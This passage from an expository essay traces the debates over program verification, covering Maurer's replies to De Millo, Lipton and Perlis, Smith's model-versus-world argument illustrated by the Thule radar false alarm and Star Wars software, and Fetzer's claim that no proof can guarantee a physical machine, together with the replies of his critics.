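Maurer replied that large proofs do break into smaller ones. A program with a main part and n subroutines requires n + 1 proofs. Each subroutine has its own precondition and postcondition, and the proof of the main part relies only on those. He admitted that the method was less secure in languages that let a subroutine alter the variables of the program that called it.

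The same separation helps when programs change. De Millo and his co-authors saw no reason a proof should carry over to a program that differed by a single line, since one wrong character can wreck a program. Maurer answered that this is true of careless changes, but that most of the old proof still holds after a careful one. Suppose a larger program uses Hoare's division program, and somebody replaces the repeated subtraction with a faster method. The new method needs a new proof, but the rest of the program relied only on x = r + y·q and r < y, which are still true.

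Maurer's reply is weaker when the customer changes the specification, because a new postcondition may affect every proof that used the old one. De Millo and his co-authors had complained that real specifications change daily or even hourly. Dividing up the proof only reduces how much of it must be redone after each change.

Cost was a further obstacle. Maurer wrote that verification had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive". He offered to prove a two-page cheque-printing program correct for about $10,000, and conceded that this was not worth the money.

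In June 2021 De Millo and Lipton discussed their paper online. Bill (2021), in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*, reported that they thought its lessons were even more relevant than before. A program of 100,000 lines was considered large in 1979, and programs now had millions of lines. Help from computers was the only hope, but it also had scaling problems. Lipton (2022), in *Discussion About Proving—Again*, reduced the argument to the claims that the correctness of real systems is terribly complex and that mathematical proof does not suit huge, complex statements.

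Vardi suggested in an editorial in *Communications* that the paper looked misguided after thirty years. Donaldson (2010) disagreed and called the paper wonderful, but accepted that verification had developed since it was written.

Slow progress in verification does not clearly support the paper's argument, because the paper may have caused some of the slowness. Bill reported that funding for verification fell after the paper appeared and that people discouraged students from entering the field. Bill later wondered whether the paper had been a self-fulfilling prophecy.

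AI has since reduced the time formal proof takes, at least in mathematics. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page paper from OpenAI. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. Cook's figure is a guess, based on the assumption that a research paper takes 20 times as much effort as an undergraduate textbook, and it measures human work, whereas the 17 hours are elapsed time. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, people would need more than 1,300 hours.

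There are similar hopes for software. Aktagon Signals' *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, a machine-written summary of an August 2026 essay from Ivan Gavran's website, describes AI tools as rapidly closing the gap that made automatic verification implausible in 1979. Its example is Igor Konnov's Lean proof that the Ben-Or protocol, which lets computers agree even if some fail, is safe. This shows that proofs of algorithms are getting easier, but De Millo and his co-authors had always allowed that people could prove algorithms correct. Easier proofs answer the rest of their objection only if somebody can also write down what a large system ought to do.

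### From a wish to a specification

A program is a formal text, but the person who wants it starts with an informal idea of what it should do. De Millo and his co-authors argued that there must be an informal step somewhere between the two, and they were surprised that anyone disagreed. Dijkstra did disagree, but the sentence he quoted from an earlier version of the paper was about the step from specification to program. Programmers can make that step formal, and he had shown them how. The 1979 paper puts the informal step between what people require and the program, which is much harder to dispute.

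Maurer did not dispute it. He distinguished program correctness, which means that the program meets its specification, from specification correctness, which means that the specification describes what the users wanted. Only program correctness can be proved, and in practice errors in the specification are usually more common. He compared a verified program to workers who follow every rule to the letter to slow a factory down. Such a program might send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not rule that out. He said that most people in the field, including himself, had overlooked the distinction until about two years earlier.

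Another correspondent, Richard Hill, wanted researchers to work on this second problem first. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing departments, which spent almost half their staff time maintaining and improving existing programs. About 40 per cent of that time went on improvements users had asked for, and only 17 per cent on emergency repairs and routine debugging. These figures suggest that proofs of the original programs would have saved less than their advocates hoped, though they don't show how much of this work came from bad specifications, because users also change their minds.

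Later examples support the three critics. In the 2021 discussion, someone recalled a talk in which Hoare had proved that a program sorted its input correctly. He then pointed out that a program that printed only zeros would also have met the specification, which required the output to be in order but didn't require it to contain the same numbers as the input. Lipton described proving a program correct and then finding that any program would have satisfied the specification.

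The comparison with the Riemann hypothesis fails here because the hypothesis is short, has not changed since 1859, and could be examined by experts without waiting for a proof. A reader of Bill's report made the same point about the Kepler conjecture. People could check that the computer had proved the right theorem, whereas a program's specification is often too long to check and keeps changing. According to the essay that Aktagon Signals summarised, the informal step remains, but newer specification languages let people explore unusual cases before they write the program.

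De Millo and his co-authors also worried that a proof that a program and its specification agree is valuable only if people wrote the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers change either the program or the specification to fit the other. The essay replies that a person still has to decide which of the two is wrong. That works if the person goes back to what the users need, but programmers learn very little from the agreement if they just alter the specification until the proof succeeds.

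### The answer "VERIFIED"

Finally, De Millo and his co-authors imagined that somebody had built an automatic verifier after all. The programmer submits a program, comes back several hours later and finds the single word "VERIFIED". The program is now provably correct, but the programmer doesn't know within what limits it will work or what will happen outside them.

Maurer replied that a proper verifier would print more than one word. It would list the postcondition and the precondition, which contains all the limits on the program. The programmer could also add a test at the start to reject any input outside those limits. For the division program, the list would include the condition that y is greater than 0, and the test would reject a divisor of 0. This answers the part of the complaint that concerns inputs, provided that somebody reads the list.

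The three also predicted that the message would never appear, because every large program contains mistakes. The answer would always be "NOT VERIFIED", however often the programmer tried again. Maurer also expected the first attempts to fail, but thought the programmer would keep working with the machine until one succeeded. By 2009 Asperti and his co-authors could cite proofs of compilers and of parts of operating systems, so the prediction was wrong for at least some substantial programs.

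The danger they described in most detail was overconfidence. Designers who are sure that a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails completely. De Millo and his co-authors called this the Titanic effect and saw an early sign of it in Euclid, a programming language intended for verification. Its designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified.

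The August 2026 essay dismisses such fears as assuming the worst about engineers, but the Euclid designers had put the assumption in writing. Still, a proof does not oblige anyone to remove safeguards such as the built-in checks that Hoare thought suitable for telephone exchanges. Engineers could use Maurer's longer message to decide where to put such checks, because each assumption it lists could turn out to be false.

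## Smith's argument that a proof shows only agreement with a model

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack on the United States after its radar signals bounced off the rising moon. The officers who assessed the warning doubted it because the station had only recently started work, relations with Moscow were not especially tense, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York. They did not launch a counterattack.

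Accounts differ on how dangerous the alarm was. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on runways for an alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* notes that some sources describe a calm check of the system and others near panic. Engineers had a reliable fix within weeks. Scripps News reports that they made the radar change frequency before a signal could reach the moon and return, which takes about two and a half seconds.

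In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox who also worked at Stanford, asked whether a proof that the warning system's program was correct would have prevented the alarm. He saw no reason to think so. The designers had not thought of the moon, so they would probably have left it out of a formal specification too, and the program could have met that specification and still raised the alarm.

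Smith wrote the paper for a symposium on how a nuclear war might start by accident, part of a congress that the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War held in Budapest from 28 June to 1 July 1985. He worried about proposals to let computers decide on a launch within seconds, which would leave people no time to recognize a false alarm from what they knew, such as where Khrushchev was.

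### The argument over Star Wars software

Another plan depended just as heavily on software. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, aimed to detect missiles in flight, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons to destroy them. Smith cited an estimate that it would need at least 10 million lines of code. At the time, researchers could prove the correctness of programs of a few hundred lines at most.

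On the day the Budapest congress opened, David Parnas resigned from the panel that advised the initiative on computing. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no general objection to weapons research. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why nobody could trust the software. Programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of battle. No test could reproduce an attack realistically. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to find and repair mistakes, but this battle would be over before anyone could do so.

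Parnas devoted one of his eight essays to program verification. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that performed neat mathematical tasks. He thought that even if size were no obstacle, there was no specification to prove the software against. If somebody did produce a proof, he wrote, "I do not know what such a proof would mean".

Some of the replies were about the size of the software. In August 1985 McCarthy drafted *Statement on SDI*, which argued that no principle of computer science rules out a correct program of 10 million lines. He cited AT&T's telephone-switching software, with close to 50 million lines, as a success. This is a fair answer to critics who relied on size alone. But telephone engineers can correct their software while people use it, and Parnas objected that nobody would have that chance in a nuclear war.

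The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, gave a fuller answer in December in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985). Its members included Richard Lipton, who had attacked program proofs in 1979. The panel agreed that software of this size would contain errors, and wanted a system that would work despite them. It recommended groups of satellites that could fight without close coordination, because close coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent in some cases and made the software much harder to test.

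Engineers could then test one group and infer how the whole system would perform, as they already did with offensive missiles. If 16 out of 20 missiles hit their targets in tests, planners can expect about four-fifths of such missiles to hit, since one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. The panel would have used proofs only for a few critical parts, such as the code that releases weapons.

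This inference works only if the groups fail independently. They would all fail together if they shared a wrong idea of what a Soviet decoy looks like. The panel also recommended a variety of designs so that an error in one would not recur in all, but every designer would still have had to rely on much the same intelligence about Soviet weapons.

Parnas debated the question at MIT in 1985 with Charles Seitz, another member of the panel. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, judged Parnas's technical argument essentially correct and thought Seitz had not refuted it. The United States never built the system, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, so no attack ever tested the software, which would have settled the question.

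### Program, model and world

Parnas was worried about an enemy who could falsify the programmers' assumptions on purpose. Smith thought that a proof left the same gap when nobody was trying to deceive the program. He drew a diagram with the computer and its program on the left, the real world on the right, and a model between them:

    program  <-->  model  <-->  world

Before writing a program, designers have to decide how to describe the part of the world it deals with. For a traffic light, they might assume that a vehicle takes a certain time to cross the junction and contains a certain amount of metal, since detectors under the road respond to metal. They then write the program in these terms. Bicycles often fail to trigger the lights because they contain too little metal.

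Logicians have an exact theory of the link between program and model, called model theory, and program verification grew out of it. Despite its name, model theory does not deal with the link between model and world, and Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of that link. Mathematicians hardly need one, because they study models and abstract structures themselves. In other fields, people did not even agree on what such a theory would look like. In the abstract of another paper, Smith called for a general theory of how representations correspond to what they represent.

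A specification also belongs on the left of the diagram, because people write it in terms of the model, so a proof that a program meets its specification never involves the link on the right. Smith once saw a traffic light turn green for the cross traffic when a tractor was only halfway across the intersection. Suppose the designers had assumed that every vehicle crosses within five seconds, and had specified that the other light must stay red for that long. A program that waits exactly five seconds provably meets this specification, but a tractor that needs ten seconds will still be crossing when the light changes.

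Smith did not blame designers for omitting details from their models, because a model that included everything would be useless. A model of how patients absorb a drug, for example, may include their weight but not their taste in music. He called models "partial" because they leave things out, and thought all reasoning was partial too.

Smith argued that a computer calculates in terms of a model, but the radar, pump or missile it controls acts on the world itself. When a computer releases a drug, the drug enters the patient's whole body, including everything the designers left out of the model. Likewise, a person ploughing a field digs up the actual field, not their idea of it. Smith thought some theorists had forgotten that computers are connected to the world in this way.

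Acting on a model can also show whether it is any good. An industrial robot may calculate the position of a wheel on a conveyor belt, reach for it and miss. If the robot has suitable sensors, it can detect the mistake and try again. This works only when the mistakes are small enough to recover from, so a missile defence system's model could not be tested this way in a nuclear war.

Simulation is the usual substitute for testing a program in the real world, but Smith argued that it tests only the link between the program and the model. Programmers build the simulated world from the same kind of model, so a simulated sky includes the moon only if somebody thought to add it.

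The Eastport Study Group relied heavily on simulation, but it also called for validation, the work of making sure that a simulation is realistic, which it said was often overlooked. It wanted several simulators so that engineers could compare their results. But it also wanted them all to use the same models, so their agreement would be poor evidence about real missiles.

Its proposal to connect the simulators to real sensors and weapons was better, because a real radar can pick up things that nobody put into the simulation. Smith's claim therefore needs a small qualification. Engineers can check a simulation, but only against measurements from outside it.

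### "Relative consistency" and the factors of 14

Smith concluded that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and to give up the word "correctness", which he found "somewhere between misleading and immoral". Maurer had already warned that a specification may not express what people want. Smith added that the model on which the specification is based may not fit the world.

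What people want may be unclear. Smith imagined a public that wants peace and a president who takes this to mean a strong defence. The Defense Department takes a strong defence to mean nuclear weapons, and its designers ask for systems that monitor radar signals. Several steps later, a technician writes a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do exactly what the technician intended and still not be what the public wanted.

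Smith used a program that factors numbers to show that even a simple specification can fail to capture what its author intended. The program receives a number C and must produce A and B such that A × B = C. It tries pairs of numbers until one works, and the programmer proves that it meets the specification. The programmer then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. It will return 1 and C for any C, because 1 × C = C.

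The programmer had wanted factors other than 1 and C but forgotten to write this down. Smith's revised specification adds that neither A nor B may equal 1. This rules out 1 and 14 but still allows −1 and −14, whose product is also 14.

Smith stopped there, but a further repair would be to require both factors to be greater than 1 and less than C. For 14, this leaves only 2 and 7, in either order. But if C is 13, no such whole numbers exist, because 13 is prime. No program can then meet the specification, and one that keeps looking for a pair will never stop. The programmer could forbid prime inputs or make the program report that C is prime. The better choice depends on what the user wants the factors for, which can't be worked out from the arithmetic.

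Smith thought that proofs had some use. To attempt one, a programmer has to make the model explicit, and this often exposes simple mistakes that the finished proof would not identify. He counted the answer 1 and 14 among these mistakes.

His own example suggests a limit to this benefit. An attempted proof that the program always finds factors between 1 and C would fail for primes, much as an attempted proof that Hoare's division program always finishes fails when the divisor is 0. But the proof for the original specification succeeds, and the programmer discovers the mistake by running the program once. If a specification demands too much, the proof fails and the programmer has to find out why, whereas demanding too little only makes the proof easier.

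### A contract for a refrigerator

The factoring program deals only with numbers, so its designers need no model of a physical environment, but Smith's next example involves one. A company wants another firm to build a refrigerator and needs a contract precise enough that it will be happy with anything that meets the terms. The contract might specify an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees Celsius, a power consumption of no more than 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre.

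A refrigerator could meet these terms and still weigh more than a ton, or fling objects across the kitchen whenever somebody opened the door. The company could add terms to exclude both, but Smith thought it could never list everything it relied on.

The terms also exclude good refrigerators. If a customer unplugs the refrigerator or puts a running toaster inside it, the temperature will rise above 6 degrees, and under a literal reading of the contract the supplier would be responsible. Most people would blame the customer, but to write that into the contract, the supplier would have to define proper use, which would require a model of the kitchen and the customer as well as the refrigerator. Contracts between people work because readers fill in the rest with common sense, which the programs of 1985 did not have.

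The supplier could protect itself with preconditions, like those in a Hoare triple, by promising the right temperature only if the refrigerator is upright and plugged in and has no toaster inside. A proof that uses such conditions is still rigorous. But somebody has to think of each condition first, which the designers at Thule failed to do in the case of the moon.

### Correct programs and reliable people

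Smith pointed out that we ordinarily call particular actions correct, rather than people. We hope that people are reliable. A soldier may be instructed to obey the commander, but a court martial can punish the soldier for obeying an order to murder women and children. Since instructions are always incomplete, we count on people to use their judgment when the instructions don't fit the situation.

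According to Smith, users also come to trust a program because it has worked well for a long time where they need it, and a proof is at best extra insurance. Of the kinds of evidence he discussed, only this experience tests the model against the world. The Star Wars software could not have gained such experience without a nuclear war.

Smith considered the suggestion that engineers should build responsibility into the computer instead. He thought the artificial intelligence of 1985 was hopelessly far from achieving this. He also argued that even a responsible machine would make mistakes, as responsible people do, because both reason with partial models. He was therefore as uneasy about a person having a few seconds to decide on a nuclear launch as about a computer doing so. He suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

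Smith's argument is therefore a reason to distrust any decision that depends on one model and leaves nobody time to notice that the model is wrong, but it is not a reason to prefer human judgment to proof in general.

### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Smith ended the paper by predicting that there would "always be another moon-rise". He based this on the fact that every model leaves things out, but that does not mean every model is wrong about the property that matters. A model used to calculate a drug dose can leave out the patient's musical tastes and still give the right dose. A traffic-light model that assumes every vehicle is as slow as the slowest on the road is inaccurate about most vehicles, but it can still give timings that are safe for all of them.

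Smith knew that most omissions do no harm. He wrote that every model fails to match the world in countless ways, and that the trouble at Thule was a "crucial and relevant" mismatch. His premise supports the narrower conclusion that a proof does not identify which omissions are crucial. His prediction also requires evidence about how often systems fail for this reason. Smith wrote that they commonly do, but he gave examples rather than accident statistics of the kind researchers later collected. Some of the failures he cited had other causes. In one false alarm, an operator had loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer that then went into live service.

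Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, criticised Smith's premise that every abstraction does a certain amount of "violence" to its subject. Ladkin replied that if he calls his jacket red, the statement is true whether or not he mentions its size or its buttons. A scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel is different, because it has its own length, and that length is wrong. Ladkin thought that Smith had treated every description as if it were a scale model.

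Ladkin was right that an omission does not make a statement about one object, such as the jacket, false. But it can ruin an argument that depends on a complete list of possibilities, as the Thule alarm shows. Something large was coming over the horizon, but it was a mistake to infer a missile attack, because that inference was safe only if nothing else could produce such an echo. By leaving out the moon, the designers in effect assumed that nothing else could. Warning systems depend on complete lists because they have to rule out every harmless cause.

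Ladkin also adapted an argument that the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley had used against John Locke. Berkeley held that if people perceived only ideas of objects, they could not tell whether the ideas resembled the objects. Similarly, Ladkin argued, if designers knew the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model was any good. Since they can tell, they must have some direct access to the world. He concluded that, in at least some cases, designers could describe the world directly in the specification, without a model.

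This counts against the view that we can never get beyond our models, but Smith did not claim that. He wrote that people often learn how good a model is by acting on it. Direct access would not have been enough at Thule either, because the designers could see the moon but it did not occur to them that it mattered to a missile-warning radar.

Ladkin's best counterexamples were mathematical programs, such as one that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers. People can be certain of the requirements for such a program, so a proof can cover everything except the hardware. The specification can even allow for a broken chip by requiring that either the answer is right or the hardware has failed. Ladkin treated human operators similarly, with a specification that requires a result only if they do their part.

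Smith had already accepted that the link between model and world is relatively unproblematic in mathematics, so these examples refute his conclusion only if he meant it to cover every program. Ladkin agreed that nobody can establish precisely whether the requirements for a drug dispenser or a missile-warning system match what its users intend, so he and Smith disagreed about whether all programs have this problem, but not about the programs that worried Smith.

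In a 1999 article on models in computer science, Fetzer returned to Smith's paper and separated several models that Smith's diagram combines. A specification models a problem, and a program models a possible solution. Both depend on some prior way of conceiving the world. A high-level programming language, which programmers find easy to read, models an abstract machine, while a low-level language, closer to the instructions a chip carries out, models a physical one.

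These distinctions help to locate the cause of a failure. At Thule, the designers had misconceived the problem. Smith also mentioned a false alarm with a very different cause. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, warning displays showed two Soviet missiles, then none, then 200, and different command posts saw different numbers. Investigators traced the fault to a single computer chip. A better model of the sky would not have prevented this alarm, because the computer had stopped behaving as its programmers assumed it would.

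## Fetzer's argument that no proof can guarantee a physical machine

Smith was mainly concerned with the world outside the computer. James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, argued that the computer is part of the physical world too, so nobody can prove what it will do. For example, a proof that the warning software was correct could not have prevented the chip failure that put 200 imaginary missiles on warning displays. Fetzer thought this limit was logical, so better proofs, specifications or tools would not remove it.

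In the abstract of *Program verification*, his article of September 1988, Fetzer gave the argument in four sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An algorithm, or method of calculation, is a logical structure. Its properties follow from its definition, so people can prove them by deduction.
2. A program that runs on a computer is a causal model of such a structure. It is a physical arrangement that makes the machine go through steps corresponding to those of the algorithm.
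3. People can learn what a causal system will do only from experience, by observing it and similar systems.
4. Experience never makes a prediction certain.
5. Therefore, no deduction can guarantee how a program will perform when a computer runs it.

Fetzer accused verifiers of equivocating between two senses of "program." He argued that they proved something about an algorithm, then spoke as if they had proved it about something that runs.

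Hoare's proof for his division program establishes that subtracting 4 repeatedly from 14 gives a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. Inside a computer, those numbers are electrical states, and a circuit does the subtracting. If a defect makes the circuit calculate 6 − 4 as 3, the remainder goes 14, 10, 6, 3, and the loop stops because 3 is less than 4. The computer then gives a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 3. This answer is wrong, since 3 + 4·3 is 15, even though Hoare's proof contains no mistake.

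### Valid arguments and sound ones

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. They call it sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Applying Hoare's proof to a particular computer requires the added premise that its circuits subtract correctly. If they don't, the argument is still valid but not sound.

Fetzer asked how anyone could know that a premise about a machine's behavior is true. An abstract machine consists only of rules, so whoever writes them can stipulate that subtracting 4 from 6 gives 2, and the machine can't break down. A physical machine is made of silicon and metal. Engineers can measure a circuit, test it and compare it with others from the same factory, but they can't make it subtract correctly by stipulation.

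Fetzer therefore distinguished two kinds of verification. Absolute verification is a conclusive deductive proof, which he thought possible only for abstract objects. An example is a proof that the division program works, given Hoare's axioms. Relative verification is a proof about a physical system, such as a proof that the program works on the computer in somebody's office. It is inconclusive because it depends on premises learned from experience.

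Testing does not supply the missing certainty either. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025), the Cambridge computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, discusses Fetzer alongside the problem of why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. He quotes Bertrand Russell's example of a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Similarly, a circuit that has subtracted correctly a billion times may fail tomorrow.

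Tests also cover only some inputs. A motorist can judge from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill, but Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Testing examines the actual machine but could easily miss this case. A proof can cover it, provided that the machine behaves as the proof assumes.

### Why Fetzer disagreed with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

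Fetzer's article was partly a response to the 1979 attack on verification by De Millo and colleagues. He rejected their reasons but agreed with their conclusion that verification could not do what its advocates hoped. De Millo and colleagues had argued that constant change and complicated specifications make verification "difficult to justify and manage", but such obstacles may shrink as tools improve. Fetzer's abstract, by contrast, ends with the claim that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

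Fetzer also thought that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had misdescribed proof. Mathematicians mostly publish and discuss proof sketches, which leave out steps. Somebody has to read a sketch to judge whether the missing steps can be filled in. A proof in the strict sense is a complete sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. It is valid or invalid whatever its readers think. If nobody read a proof of a program, people might not believe it, but that would not make it invalid.

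If every programmer loved reading such proofs, that would answer De Millo and his co-authors but not Fetzer, because the readers would know no more about the circuits than before. Conversely, nobody has had time to read all 17 million lines of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026, but Fetzer's objection does not affect the theorem, which is about numbers, not a machine.

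Anyone who believes the theorem because Lean accepted the proof is relying on the computers that ran Lean. Lean's maintainers reported that dozens of people had compiled the code with the same result. That makes a hardware error very unlikely, but it is evidence from experience. Reading a proof on paper also involves relying on experience, since readers make mistakes too.

### The letter from ten computer scientists

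*Editorial Process Verification* mainly accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, a position that nobody held. Its signatories, whom Fetzer nicknamed the "Gang of Ten", included David Gries of Cornell, Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine and Peter Neumann of SRI. They wrote that he had treated verification as if it were meant to provide an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, but had not cited anyone who had claimed this in print. They added that many technical papers carefully set out the limits of proof.

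Fetzer had also written that programs in assembly language, which is close to a machine's own instructions, are not suited to verification. The ten said this was untrue and that he seemed unaware of a large body of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. His argument would also apply to anything researchers learn by studying a program without running it, which includes most of theoretical computer science.

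Fetzer answered that even if the phrase "conclusive absolute verification" was not in print, the idea was, in publications by Hoare and Dijkstra that he had cited. He said he was not attacking a straw man, because his target was Hoare's own account of verification. He denied having concluded that verification was useless, saying he had argued that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance. He also said his argument threatened results in theoretical computer science only if people misunderstood what those results showed.

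He conceded that his sentence about assembly language "may be literally false", but said that such programs were no easier to verify than others. His example had been aircraft software that handles a continuous stream of sensor data. He added that some cruise missiles could reprogram themselves on the way to their targets, and jokingly suggested that the ten ride along and verify the new programs as they appeared. But the software that writes the new programs is itself a program, and somebody could prove before launch that everything it writes will meet a given specification. A proof that a compiler always translates correctly works this way.

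Fetzer had a better answer on compilers, operating systems and hardware. He wrote that the ones that run are physical things, so any verification of them is relative to assumptions. Proving the compiler correct removes one assumption from a proof about a program, and proving the chip's design correct removes another. But no proof can remove the assumption that a particular chip matches its design.

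The ten had also blamed the editors. Denning explained that the manuscript could have gone to either of two departments at the magazine, dependable computing under John Rushby or social aspects of computing under Rob Kling. It went to Kling because it was presented as a philosophical treatment of verification and social processes. Kling ran the four reviews and four rounds of revision, which Denning considered more rigorous than the association's policy required.

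Denning did not say whether any of the four reviewers worked on verification. The sentence about assembly language remained through every round of review, which suggests that no verification specialist had read it closely. Rushby was now organising a special section on the best work in the field, and Denning credited Fetzer's article with prompting it.

### Whether anybody had promised certainty

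The ten were wrong to suggest that Fetzer had invented the view he attacked, because Hoare had come close to stating it. Hoare had called proof "technically, a completely reliable method", and Fetzer used nearly the same words for what he denied. Charlie Martin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of Fetzer's fiercest critics, said he proved his own programs correct almost without exception, but even he thought Hoare had gone too far. In the online discussion *Reasons why you don't prove your programs are correct* (1990), which D. E. Stevenson of Clemson University started, Martin complained that Hoare had said in print that proven programs need no testing, and he called this "Hoare's Folly".

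Yet Hoare had also written in 1969 that the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in a fully verified system, which concedes Fetzer's main point. Other verifiers had been more explicit, and the following month Martin quoted two of them. In a 1982 textbook, Berg and his co-authors wrote that hardware is subject to the laws of nature, so there is no "bottom line" at which anyone can show that running a program is guaranteed to have the desired effect.

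The other was Donald Good, who in 1985 listed several reasons why a proved program might still misbehave. Its specification might be wrong or incomplete, somebody might have assumed a false lemma, or the compiler or hardware might malfunction. He concluded that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes". Good was one of the ten who signed the letter, which recommended his 1985 article to readers. Hoare had co-edited the book in which the article appeared.

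In *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), a message posted from his philosophy department's account, Fetzer told Martin that he had criticised Hoare's position and not the verification community. But the abstract of Fetzer's article does not mention Hoare. It is about "the notion of program verification", and a reader would naturally take it to cover the whole field.

Some readers took it that way or went further. In Stevenson's discussion, Joshua Levy, a programmer, cited the article to support doubts that anyone could write software to prove programs correct. Fetzer's argument doesn't imply this, because it concerns how much such a proof would guarantee, not whether a computer could find one.

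The straw-man charge is therefore half right. Hoare did make the claim Fetzer attacked, in his boldest sentences, but Fetzer presented his conclusion as if it refuted a whole field, when leading members of that field had already accepted it in print. People outside the field may have needed the reminder more. Graydon (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, reported meeting several people who seemed to think they could learn from a software proof what real chips would do in all circumstances.

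Martin thought engineers could handle the problem by writing down whatever they could not prove and having the computer check it while the program ran. For example, the division program could finish by calculating r + y·q and comparing the result with x. On the defective machine described earlier, it would get 15 instead of 14 and could report an error. This would work unless the defect also spoiled the check. Geoff Clemm, another participant, said he would be very happy with a program that failed only if the hardware added 1 and 1 and got 3.

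### A refrigerator that provably meets its specification

Peter Ladkin, who had criticised Smith's view of models, thought Fetzer's conclusion was false. In a 2014 message to the same mailing list as Graydon's, Ladkin argued that a program can be correct only with respect to a specification, so whether anyone can prove it correct depends on the specification.

Ladkin's counterexample uses a specification of the form "P or not P", where P can be any statement. He took his own refrigerator as an example, and admitted that it did not keep things cold. If P is "the refrigerator is cold", the specification requires the refrigerator either to be cold or not to be cold. The refrigerator provably complies, because the specification is met whether P is true or false. The same proof works for any program on any machine, even one with a broken chip.

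*Communications* did not print the refutation. According to Ladkin, the editor replied that Fetzer's article was a couple of years old and asked for something more current. In a later message, Ladkin (2019) wrote that Fetzer's argument failed because it left out specifications.

Graydon did not think the example showed anything interesting, since nobody cares about a specification that lets a program do anything or nothing. He was interested only in specifications that serve some engineering purpose. Ladkin replied that a counterexample only has to show that a general claim is false and that the argument for it contains a mistake, and that it does this best when it is obvious. The best reply to a complicated argument that 2 + 2 = 5, he said, is to put four oranges on a table. Anyone who still liked Fetzer's claim was free to modify it and keep what they could.

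The mistake is in the third step of the argument. People need experience only for predictions that could turn out false, not to know that a refrigerator will be either cold or not cold. The corrected conclusion is that no deduction can guarantee that a physical machine will meet a specification it could fail to meet, such as a requirement that a refrigerator stay between 3 and 6 degrees. This covers every specification that an engineer would bother to write, because the purpose of a specification is to rule something out.

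The corrected claim is true but close to a truism. If a machine could fail to meet a specification, logic alone obviously can't show that it will succeed. Martin had made a similar complaint about the original claim when he told Fetzer that it was as widely known as the fact that ice melts.

In 1996 Ladkin described a kind of specification that falls between his empty one and an ordinary one. It requires that either the answer is right or the hardware has failed. The defective machine that gave a remainder of 3 meets this specification, because its circuit had failed. If "failed" means that the machine departed from the description used in the proof, a proof of the program guarantees that the physical machine will meet the specification. This guarantee is useful because engineers can look for the cause of any wrong answer in the machine and not in the program. But a pilot needs the right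 answer, and to expect one the pilot must also have reason to think that the hardware is working. Only experience can provide that reason.

### From program texts to running programs

In *Philosophical aspects of program verification*, Fetzer (1991) reviewed the controversy and answered his critics by asking more generally what hardware and software are and what people can know about their performance. He cited an October 1989 *New York Times* report headlined "Top-of-Line Intel Chip Is Flawed".

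By then the two sides had moved closer together. Early in 1990 Mark Ardis and David Gries, two of the ten signatories, had debated Fetzer at a computing conference. According to Fetzer's message to Martin, they disowned the view that formal verification should be the principal way of assessing whether software is reliable. Fetzer also rejected that view, and said he had always accepted that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics. The remaining dispute was mostly about how much confidence a relative verification should give.

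Nelson (1992), in *Deductive program verification (a practitioner's commentary)*, went further than Fetzer, arguing that a proof about an algorithm "cannot be relevant" to a program's execution because the proof depends on assumptions that do not hold for real computers. In Nelson's view, a program's text is only a script, and people need to verify empirically the process it starts in a computer and the wider context in which that process happens.

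"Cannot be relevant" is too strong, because a false assumption makes a proof irrelevant to an execution only if the execution depends on that assumption. Hoare's arithmetic has no largest number, while a computer's does. But when the division program divides 14 by 4, no number in the calculation is larger than 14, so the difference does not matter on any working computer that can represent numbers up to 14.

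Nelson ended the abstract more moderately, allowing deduction "no more, and no less" of a role than it has in the empirical sciences, where its role is large. Astronomers, for example, deduce the time of an eclipse from laws of motion and measurements of the moon's current position, and they are rarely wrong. Paulson objects to Fetzer on similar grounds, noting that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem and has quite dramatic effects in the real world. But physicists trust the equation because experiments agree with it, so it is an example of relative verification in Fetzer's sense. It shows how reliable relative verification can be, which Fetzer's argument does not rule out.

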